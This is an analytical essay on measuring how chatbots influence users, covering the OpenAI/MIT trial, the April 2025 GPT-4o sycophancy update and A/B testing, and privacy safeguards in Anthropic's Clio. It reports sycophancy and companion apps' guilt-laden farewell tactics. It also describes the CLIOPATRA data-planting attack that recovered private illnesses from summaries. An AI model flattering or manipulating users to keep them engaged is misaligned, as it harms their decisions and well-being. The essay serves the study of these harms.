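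The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and told them to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (roughly, compulsive) use.

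The clearest causal result is that the version of the product changed how long people used it, at least among those who finished the trial. People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text.

The results on well-being are harder to interpret. Among people with equal daily use, those with either voice ended the month less lonely and less dependent than those with text. The differences were around a tenth of a point or less, on scales that run to four or five, and they faded with heavier use. But comparing people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment, because the voices increased use. At six minutes a day, for example, it compares typical users of the engaging voice with unusually keen users of text. It would also leave out any harm the engaging voice did by keeping people talking.

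The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The parts of the project agreed on some points and disagreed on another:

| | Ordinary use and survey | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | More emotional cues; slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend | More dependence and loneliness; less time with other people |
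| How concentrated emotional use was | Mostly in a small group | A small group used ChatGPT far more than required, and showed more cues |
| Voice compared with text | Most cues 3 to 10 times as common with voice | No clear increase with voice; text often had more |

The agreement about heavy users makes it more likely that the pattern is real, but it doesn't show that heavy use causes harm. Even in the trial, nobody assigned people to use ChatGPT more, so this part of it has the same weakness as the logs. Participants who began with less social contact went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Isolation could therefore lead to heavy use, heavy use could lead to isolation, or both could happen.

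The disagreement about voice is more informative. From the logs alone, an analyst could easily have concluded that talking aloud to ChatGPT makes people more emotional. When the researchers assigned who would use voice, most of the difference between voice users and others disappeared. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional engagement choose to use voice. Attributing the difference to voice itself would have been a large error, of the same kind that Gordon's teams found at Facebook.

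The comparison is imperfect because the trial used modified voices and nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. According to MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, both studies also excluded people who said they were under 18.

Following people for longer doesn't by itself separate the effects of heavy use from its causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently through less contact with people. The researchers corrected statistically for those who dropped out, but participants chose how much to use the app. A failing marriage, for example, could lead someone to see less of their friends, turn to a chatbot and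 feel worse.

Researchers can avoid this by varying the AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AIs that sought a relationship with the user to AIs that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AIs made people feel about 2.5 percentage points better in the moment, but the benefit shrank over repeated conversations and did not lead to better psychosocial health. This is evidence of how a companion's design affects people, but not of whether they would be better off without one.

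### "Before you go"

Companion apps may try to influence people when they say goodbye. The study by De Freitas and colleagues is a good illustration of how to combine records with experiments, but its summary describes "1,200 real farewells", which is misleading. The real users are in a preliminary study. It found that people said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a well-being app. (A third set of conversations came from participants in an earlier experiment.)

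The researchers generated the 1,200 farewells themselves by having GPT-4o pose as a user on six companion apps, exchange four messages with each chatbot and then send a prewritten goodbye. Two people checked the replies for tactics such as guilt, neediness or hints that the user would miss out on something. They found at least one in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The published average of 37.4% excludes the sixth app, Flourish, which had none. This is good evidence of how the apps behaved towards a new user after a short chat, but it doesn't show how often real users met these tactics or how they responded.

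To test whether the tactics work, the researchers set up their own chatbot and paid 1,161 people to talk to it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants who got a neutral farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Participants also stayed longer, though by less, when the chatbot made them feel guilty, acted needy or pretended to grab their arm. Because the researchers randomly assigned the replies, this is rung 4 evidence of influence on a small action.

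It is less clear whether it is also manipulation. Participants' ratings suggested that they stayed after the "one more thing" message out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. In a later experiment, people who read that message rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to stop using the app. A company that waited for complaints could therefore miss the most effective tactic. But a friend with something to add might use the same words, so the message exploits curiosity most clearly when the chatbot has nothing to add.

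The participants were also leaving because the researchers told them to. A real user who needs to sleep or collect a child might ignore the message, while a lonely user who has known the character for a year might stay for an hour. The companies could find out how real users respond from their own logs, which show whether a user keeps chatting after saying goodbye. If an app replies manipulatively to some goodbyes and not to others, the variation may be close to the lottery described above. Goodbyes are therefore one of the few cases in which existing logs could show that an AI changed what real users did.

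### Do people follow the advice?

Researchers have to ask people about decisions they make after the chat ends. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

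Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice. That share could include people whom the AI didn't influence, because someone who had already booked a doctor's appointment could truthfully say they followed GPT-4o's advice to see a doctor.

Subtracting the control group's rate doesn't fix this. In that group, 59.5% said they had followed advice, but the advice was about hobbies. The 16-point gap shows that people who discussed a personal problem were more likely to report following advice than people who discussed a hobby. It doesn't show how many of them would have acted differently without talking to the AI.

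The cleanest comparison is between participants whose AI had their personal details and questionnaire answers and participants whose AI did not. In the first group, 77.7% said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 73.6% in the second. The researchers assigned participants to the groups at random, so the information probably caused the four-point difference, though the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to eight points. Users who have told a chatbot about their lives for years might be affected more.

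Some weaker evidence suggests that people were not just doing what they had already planned. Participants were more likely to follow advice they found surprising, and surprising advice is less likely to match an existing plan. They also reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. But all of this is self-reported, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

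Following advice is not a sign of manipulation either. The trial blocked replies that a classifier judged harmful, so participants mostly received sensible suggestions, which can be rational to follow. An experiment by Landes and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you*, found that people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications, which suggests that they judge the reasons. But an exploratory analysis by Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the AI flattered them more. The study did not vary flattery at random, so this result is only a reason to test whether flattery makes people more likely to follow advice.

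People who got advice on a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards, and by the follow-up they felt no different from people who had chatted about hobbies. Among those who got advice, the version with personal information led to slightly higher well-being than the version without it.

Researchers could test influence better by asking people with similar problems what they intend to do, letting a random half consult the AI, and later asking everyone about the same specific actions.

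## What can a company's A/B tests reveal, and what did the GPT-4o test miss?

A/B tests can supply the comparison that logs lack, and companies routinely run them on ordinary users during normal use. How much a company learns depends on the outcomes it chooses to measure. When OpenAI tested a new version of ChatGPT's main model in April 2025, it mainly measured whether people liked the model and came back to it.

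### How an A/B test works

Suppose a company has trained a warmer chatbot and is deciding whether to release it. It first chooses the outcome it will base the decision on, such as the share of users who return the next day. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, call this the "overall evaluation criterion".

Software then randomly assigns some users to the warmer model and others to the existing one, and each person keeps the same version throughout the test. Afterward, the company compares the two groups' averages and calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least that large if the models had the same effect. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the company usually treats the difference as real.

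Random assignment deals with the confounding that makes logs hard to interpret, because both groups contain about the same share of people who would leave their partners anyway, and the company doesn't have to know who they are. Engineers can check the system with an *A/A test*, which gives both groups the same product. A significant difference should then appear only about 5% of the time.

Kohavi's team at Microsoft report that only a third of the ideas tested there improved the metric they were meant to improve. If experienced designers are this bad at predicting what users will do, intuitions about how chatbots influence people deserve some suspicion too.

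### How many people a test needs

The most serious harms from chatbots are probably rare, and it takes a very large test to detect a change in something rare. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the average of the two groups' rates and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 comes from wanting 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

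OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Suppose a warmer model would raise that to 0.18%. Then p is 0.00165, d is 0.0003, and each group needs about 287,000 people. Among 800 million weekly users, that rise would mean another 240,000 people showing these signs.

The 981 people who finished the month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT would be expected to include one or two such cases. If the researchers had split those people into two equal groups, they would have had a good chance of detecting an increase only if the rate had risen about thirteenfold, to 2%. This estimate is rough because the formula is less accurate with so few cases. The trial could still detect changes in average loneliness, because everyone has a loneliness score.

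The table applies the formula to other rises from 0.15%.

| Rate with the new version | Extra people affected, out of 800 million | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30% | 1.2 million | 15,700 |
| 0.18% | 240,000 | 287,000 |
| 0.165% | 120,000 | 1.1 million |
| 0.155% | 40,000 | 9.6 million |

A university with a lot of money could perhaps manage the first row, but only a company with a very popular product could manage the last two.

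These figures apply only if the company's classifier makes no errors. If it flagged every real case but also wrongly flagged 0.15% of users in each group, the measured rate would rise from 0.30% to 0.33%, and the company would need about 548,000 people per group instead of 287,000 to detect the increase.

Counting conversations instead of people creates another problem, because one very attached user might account for hundreds of conversations. Zhou and colleagues show that treating those conversations as independent makes a test look more precise than it is. In one of their worked examples, the standard formula gives a sample size of 1,440 sessions, but the test needs nearly 4,000.

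### How small an effect Facebook could detect

Two Facebook experiments show what a platform can do with numbers like these. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, about 60 million American adults saw a message at the top of their feed encouraging them to vote. The message had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed the button. About 611,000 people got the message without the pictures, and 613,000 got no message.

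In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records to see who had voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' pictures than among people who saw no message. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.06 and 0.72 points.

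That range is wide for an experiment on 61 million people because precision depends much more on the size of the smallest group than on the total. Facebook put only 1% of users in the group without a message, and the researchers could match only about a tenth of all users to voting records. If the match rate was the same in every group, they had voting records for about 63,000 people who got no message.

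The message without pictures had no measurable effect on turnout, so people who saw the pictures must have responded to their friends' example and not to the polling information. The result is good evidence of influence on an important action (rung 4), but whether it was manipulation depends on the definition. The pictures put some social pressure on people and also gave them true information about what their friends had done.

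Facebook would have overestimated the pictures' effect on voting if it had relied on clicks. Adding the pictures raised the share of people who pressed "I Voted" by 2.08 percentage points, about five times the increase in actual voting. Pressing the button showed a user's friends that they had voted, so some people may have pressed it to look good.

The message also affected people who did not receive it. Bond and colleagues estimate that it produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through users' close friends. The second estimate depends on more assumptions, but if it is roughly right, a test that measured only recipients' votes would have missed most of the effect. Similarly, if a chatbot writes messages to users' partners, a test that measured only the users could miss most of its effect. Facebook repeated the voting experiment in 2012 with 120 million users, according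 to AAAS's *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015).

The other experiment tested whether emotions spread between friends. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts in 689,003 people's feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report that when people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Facebook also hid a similar number of posts at random from a comparison group, so the change was caused by the emotional content of the hidden posts, not by the number hidden.

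The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, too small for any ordinary lab study to detect. The researchers measured only words, but concluded that emotions had spread from one person to another. Someone whose feed is gloomy might hold back a cheerful post out of tact, without feeling any worse. Tact could also explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words, a result that the researchers argue simple mimicry can't explain.

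### The dispute over consent

The emotion experiment caused an argument over whether Facebook should have asked people first. The paper said users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its rules on human research didn't apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

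The journal then published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, by its editor-in-chief, Verma. As a private company, Facebook had no duty to follow the US government's rules for research on people, and the journal's editors had thought it appropriate to publish the study. But Verma called it a matter of concern that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The voters also took part in their experiment "unwittingly", according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*.

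A company can therefore run experiments on its users that a university probably could not. The results are valuable partly because people who don't know they are in a study can't try to please the researchers. But users might reasonably object to being studied without their knowledge, especially if the experiment concerned something as personal as their marriages.

### How OpenAI chose the April 2025 update

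The GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of a chatbot company relying on an A/B test and regretting it. The two main accounts are OpenAI's own and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring those responses on several *reward signals*, and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes to memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked useful on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

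Engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Expert staff also try out each model by hand, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The accounts differ on what these testers said. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged", although some testers thought the model seemed slightly off and some worried about its tone and style. According to the Times, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

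The two accounts may partly describe the same complaint, since over-the-top validation is a matter of tone. But if the team was discussing sycophancy by name before the release, OpenAI's account understates how clearly its staff had warned it. In both accounts, OpenAI went with the positive test results over the testers' impressions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, then began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

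The previous version, called GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG anyway, because going back further would have undone improvements in maths, science and coding.

Neither account gives the number of people in the A/B test, its length or the size of HH's lead, so the preference for HH could have been large and clear or only slight.

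### Why sycophancy counted as success

The test was probably accurate about what it measured. OpenAI assigned versions at random, so if the employees' account is right, HH *caused* people to return more often, which is rung 4 evidence of influence on a small action. OpenAI's mistake was to treat approval and return visits as signs that the model was better for users, since a more flattering model will do well on both if people enjoy flattery.

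The training made this worse because OpenAI had rewarded the model for responses that get a thumbs-up, and then used thumbs-ups as one measure of whether the new model was better. A model trained this way should do well on that measure even if its advice is no better. Side-by-side preferences and return visits are separate measures, but flattery can raise them too. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test to check these results against, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

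An A/B test also compares a new version only with an alternative the company chooses, usually the current version. If each update flatters users slightly more than the last and they like it slightly better, every update will win its test. Altman's remark suggests that something like this had already begun with GG. A company could detect this drift by keeping a small group of users on an old version for many months.

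Microsoft had a similar problem with its search engine, Bing. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave some users very poor search results during an experiment. The bug appeared to advance two of the company's main goals, raising the number of different searches per person by over 10% and revenue per person by over 30%. This happened because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and the advertisements looked better next to bad results.

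Kohavi and colleagues recommend counting how often each person comes back, reasoning that satisfied users return more. HH did well on a similar measure. Counting return visits makes sense for a search engine, because people who keep getting bad results can easily switch to a rival. It is riskier for a chatbot, because dependence can also bring people back.

Ratings of Claude give some direct evidence that approval and harm can go together. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it isn't just due to people giving more thumbs-downs when Claude fails to fix their code.

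Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. They gave well below-average ratings to conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, which is unsurprising because the classifier often identified those cases by the user's regret. The results suggest that thumbs ratings can detect harm only if users have noticed it.

These ratings are limited evidence because people choose whether to give them, and nobody knows whether the same users would have rated a more careful reply even higher. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that users would punish a chatbot for distorting their beliefs.

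Companies also use *preference models*, which predict how people would judge a response and can supply the reward in training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts chosen to elicit disempowering replies, then selected the replies that the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the rate of disempowering replies, so the preference model did little to discourage them, though it may be less of a problem than raw thumbs-ups.

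### What a short test and an average can hide

If Ruth had been in the HH group, her data would have counted in favour of HH, because she pressed thumbs-up and came back on each of the next three evenings. Any regret about leaving Daniel would have come at least five weeks later, when the test was probably over.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who come to regret what they did, but less with those who keep believing something false the chatbot told them, because they may stay satisfied for years.

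Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If users return on 40% of days with the old model and 41% with the new one, everyone may be returning slightly more often, or 1.7% of people may have gone from returning on 40% of days to returning every day while the rest behave as before. Both would produce the same average, but with ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time, the second would mean that more than eight million people had started using it daily.

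The company could distinguish these possibilities by comparing how many people in each group use the product very heavily. For rarer problems, it would have to look for them directly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that during this period OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it could not have compared the two groups on either.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Ratings and return visits would miss outcomes like these. The cases don't show what HH did, since it was available to everyone for only a few days. Two groups of 287,000 people would have been only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so OpenAI had enough users to look for changes in quite rare outcomes.

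### An experiment that followed people's behaviour

Researchers can sometimes see what people do after a chat without asking them. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade people to stop posting abusive comments on Reddit. They worked with the volunteer moderators of seven communities between August 2023 and April 2024, using GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4.

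Foote and colleagues invited 7,393 people who had recently had a comment removed that a separate classifier also labeled toxic. About 12%, or 893 people, agreed to take part without pay. The researchers randomly assigned 553 of them to talk to one of five chatbots and 340 to a control group that had no conversation. Some chatbots discussed the removed comment, using stories or the community's rules to explain what was wrong with it. Others asked broader questions, such as whether the person had done anything online that they weren't proud of.

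Many of the conversations seemed to go well. Users reflected on their own behaviour in 34% of conversations with the broader chatbots and 12% with the others. One person called the chat cathartic and promised to spread less toxicity. The researchers compared people's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. They found no significant difference between the chatbot groups and the control group in how toxic people's comments were, how much they posted, or whether moderators removed more of their comments.

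People who had reflective conversations didn't improve more than people who had hostile ones. With only the chat logs, the researchers could easily have concluded that the chatbots were reforming people. Foote and colleagues suggest that some participants may have wanted to look good, or may have meant what they said but not managed to change. They also found signs that the people who had reflective conversations seldom posted abuse anyway.

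The experiment was too small to detect an effect the size of Facebook's on voting. If 20% to 50% of the control group had another comment removed, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of at least roughly eight to ten percentage points. The chats were also short, typically with three messages from each side, and the chatbots were openly trying to change people who hadn't asked for help. A sycophantic chatbot encourages people to do what they already want to do, which is probably much easier.

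Foote and colleagues asked for consent, which Facebook had not, and most people ignored or declined the invitation, so the results apply to the 12% who were willing to talk to such a chatbot. Experimenting on everyone without asking would have avoided that selection bias but raised the same objections as Facebook's experiment.

### What a test for manipulation would measure

OpenAI has since used A/B tests to measure sycophancy directly. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5's main model with the latest GPT-4o, using a random sample of responses from early tests on real users. Sycophancy was less common with GPT-5, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

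This is a clear improvement on the April test, because flattery now counts against a model. But the card gives only the relative change, so the rate could have fallen from 10% of responses to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%. As with Claude Opus 4.7, some of the fall may also come from the model learning to score well with its grader, because OpenAI had used sycophancy scores as a reward in training.

The GPT-5 result and the improvement in responses to people in distress that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both concern what the chatbot wrote (rung 2), not how it affected people. After complaints that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI made it warmer in August 2025 and announced that "internal tests" showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI gave "Good question" as an example of the new warmth, but Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* points out that the company didn't explain how such praise differs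 from sycophancy.

To find out whether a chatbot manipulates people, a company would have to link the chatbot's behaviour to what happens to users afterwards. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) notes that few studies of deployed chatbots have done this. The company would also have to change one behaviour at a time. HH differed from GG in several ways, including its memory and training data, so even if the test had proven an effect on users' lives, it would not have shown that flattery caused it.

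*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) isolates the effect of sycophancy in a lab study. Participants made a series of decisions, some on their own and some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot's instructions were the same except that one version encouraged it to be more sycophantic. A company could run a similar comparison in real conversations about relationships. It could also vary the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps' replies to goodbyes, such as ignoring the goodbye or suggesting that the user is leaving too soon.

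The company would then have to ask both groups what they did. In the invented example, where a chatbot raises the share of people who leave their partner from 9% to 10%, the company would need answers from about 13,500 people in each group to detect the difference. A large company could get that many. The answers could still be misleading if, for example, people who had left and regretted it were less willing to reply.

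A difference between the groups would show influence, but better advice could also cause some people to leave. To distinguish better advice from exploitation, the company could include problems in which the facts are known and the user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A chatbot that informs people should make them more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. If it makes them more confident in both cases, it is probably exploiting their wish to be right. The company could also tell participants afterwards how it set up the chatbot and ask whether they stand by their decisions, although people often defend a choice they have already made.

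The company should decide before the test which small groups to examine separately, such as very heavy users and people in distress. If it searches through hundreds of groups afterwards, it will find some alarming differences by chance. It should also avoid making anyone's chatbot more manipulative for the experiment, since making the chatbot less flattering for a random half of users gives much the same comparison and is easier to justify to the people involved.

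## How do privacy protections limit the evidence?

To learn whether its chatbot breaks up relationships, a company would have to connect what the chatbot told people with what they did weeks later. Privacy rules exist partly to prevent that. Ruth told a chatbot about her partner, her doubts and her plans, and she may not want an analyst to read them. Daniel never agreed to any of it. But the rules that protect them also hide some kinds of influence, especially influence that builds over weeks or affects few people.

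### What each safeguard costs

Anthropic Insights, the tool behind most of the Claude studies, has four layers of privacy protection. A model describes each conversation and leaves out personal details. The tool then discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A model summarises each remaining cluster, again without personal details, and another model removes any summary that still contains them. In Anthropic's test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw chats contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the cluster summaries.

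The first layer removes details that a study of manipulation may need. A description like "the user seeks advice about a partner" leaves out what Ruth said Daniel had done and how the chatbot judged him. Long chats probably lose the most. When Anthropic's staff compared 200 descriptions with the conversations, they found that 93% of the descriptions of ordinary chats were accurate. The main errors were descriptions of long conversations that left out some of the topics. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues used rated the chats rather than the descriptions, so the lost detail affects what people can learn about a flagged conversation more than whether it is flagged.

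Removing names can also hide political influence. Anthropic counts information as private if it could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15, and says its protections may hide clusters about some public figures and organisations. If a chatbot kept praising one candidate for a town council, the summary might show only that users asked about local elections, or the final check might remove the summary.

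The minimum cluster size hides rare behaviour. If the minimum is 50 conversations in a sample of 1.5 million, a pattern must occur in at least one conversation in 30,000 to get its own cluster. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a pattern just below that limit would occur more than 3,000 times daily. The company could find rarer patterns by analysing more conversations. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so 15 million would have cost roughly $7,300, though larger models would cost more.

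A cluster also needs several accounts, so more data wouldn't reveal a pattern that came from a single person. Someone who spent months planning a wedding with a chatbot could produce hundreds of similar conversations and still not appear. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the tool also merges some clusters that are too small, so a rare behaviour may end up under a vaguer label.

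Researchers lose less evidence to privacy protections if they know what to look for, because the tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. Sharma and colleagues could report about 270 conversations with signs of distorted actions because they had asked about those signs. They probably couldn't have discovered an unfamiliar manipulative tactic that appeared in only ten conversations.

### Chats that researchers can't read or connect

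According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company's staff have no access to raw conversations when they use Clio for research. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that this makes mistakes hard to catch. Some questions that had worked when outside researchers tested them on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

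The mistakes may also make Claude look worse than it is. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will do so even where there is none, and that a cluster label may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic checked the tool's accuracy on clusters about topics, but not on clusters about a model's behaviour or a user's emotions, which matter most here. Anthropic also advises against using cluster sizes to estimate how common a harm is. That advice applies to Sharma and colleagues' estimates for particular patterns of distortion, but not to their severity rates.

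Influence that builds over weeks is even harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues say privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, although they expect small distortions to compound. Suppose the chatbot told Ruth on Monday that Daniel sounded inconsiderate, on Thursday that she was describing a pattern, and a week later that men like him rarely change. A classifier might rate each conversation as mild, even if together they took her from being annoyed with Daniel to being certain about him.

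Randomly sampling conversations would break up most people's histories even without a privacy rule. If a company sampled 1.5 million of 700 million conversations in a week, someone with 40 of them would have a 92% chance of not appearing in the sample and about a 0.3% chance of appearing more than once. To study gradual influence, the company has to sample people and keep each person's chats together. OpenAI did something like this when it followed heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. It used classifiers instead of human readers, so companies can link chats without anyone reading them.

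Linking data from the same person over time makes that person easier to identify. Anthropic's privacy assessment relies partly on each study having its own random sample, and the company says it would have to revisit the assessment if it supported research that followed the same people over time.

Deletion limits how far back a study can go. If a company deletes chats after a month, nobody can later examine the start of a delusion that took six months to develop, or run a better classifier on the old conversations. Users may also delete the chats they most regret.

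Anthropic relaxes several of these privacy rules when it looks for misuse. The tool then runs without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic has used the tool to find spammers and people reselling access to Claude. A search for misuse is unlikely to find users whom Claude has misled, because being misled doesn't break any rules. Anthropic could use the same restricted access to look for people Claude may have harmed.

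### Do the safeguards work?

The safeguards that limit this evidence may not reliably protect people. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could defeat them by adding specially written chats to the data. The researchers attacked a copy of Anthropic's system on their own computers, not the live version. The targets were 100 artificial medical conversations, each mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn their illness from the published summaries.

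The attack recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases when Alibaba's Qwen models ran the system, and in 17% with Claude models, which Anthropic's instructions were written for. The attack gave no answer in the other cases, and nearly all the answers it gave were correct. Someone guessing from the same personal details would have been right 22% of the time, but wouldn't have known which guesses to trust.

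Larger samples gave more protection. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, the attack succeeded for 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Anthropic's own studies use even larger samples. But the attack is still serious for the 2% affected, and an average is a poor guide to the risk for someone with an unusual history.

Across the four families of models tested, the automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that had revealed an illness, and it gave more than half of them the top privacy score. Anthropic had found its checker 98% accurate, but its test set contained made-up private information such as names and addresses. The summaries that revealed an illness lacked such obvious identifiers, and the checker treated age, gender and symptoms as harmless even when together they pointed to one person.

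When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. Anthropic later gave a privacy group at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from summaries the company was about to publish. The group identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which will hide more of the rare behaviour in the data.

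Anthropic considers planted chats possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know when a study was sampling conversations or what it was about, and the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample and get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They add that malicious users reportedly already send Claude very large numbers of conversations, and that an audit is most informative when it is designed around a stronger attacker than seems likely.

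The audit is good evidence that a skilled reader can't easily identify people from the published summaries, but weak evidence about attackers who interfere with the data beforehand, the kind of attack *CLIOPATRA* tested. Kairouz, who works at Google, also co-wrote the paper on Google's alternative system, described below, but the researchers' criticism doesn't depend on that system being good.

A badly designed summary can leak private details even without an attacker. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable text in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted the conversations, planted text leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and deleting text that looked like personal details eliminated these leaks.

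This test was easy to pass because the deletion rules covered the kinds of text that Mehta had planted. They would have missed a description that identifies someone without a name or number. The result of 50 out of 52 also doesn't apply to Anthropic's summaries, which don't quote users. A more informative result is that the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32, while the remaining clusters still contained 93% of the planted text. The safeguards therefore probably removed few conversations, mostly on uncommon subjects.

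### Privacy by adding noise

*Differential privacy* replaces judgements about what looks private with a mathematical guarantee. An analysis is differentially private if adding or removing one conversation hardly changes the probability of any result:

Pr[result with the conversation] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result without it] + δ

The inequality must also hold with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is, with smaller values being stricter, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including Ruth's chat can make any published result at most about 1.1 times as likely. An attacker who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether her chat was in the data, whatever else the attacker knows.

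Before publishing a count, the company adds random noise, typically drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. Noise of that size might change a count of 5 to 19 or −9, which hides the pattern, but changing 5,000 to 5,014 makes no practical difference.

The table also applies this to two counts from Sharma and colleagues' study. In the last column, the protection covers everything a person wrote. This assumes that one person could contribute up to 40 of the conversations counted, so the noise must be 40 times as large.

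| True number of conversations | Typical error, protecting one conversation | Typical error, protecting a person with up to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 283% | Over 11,000% |
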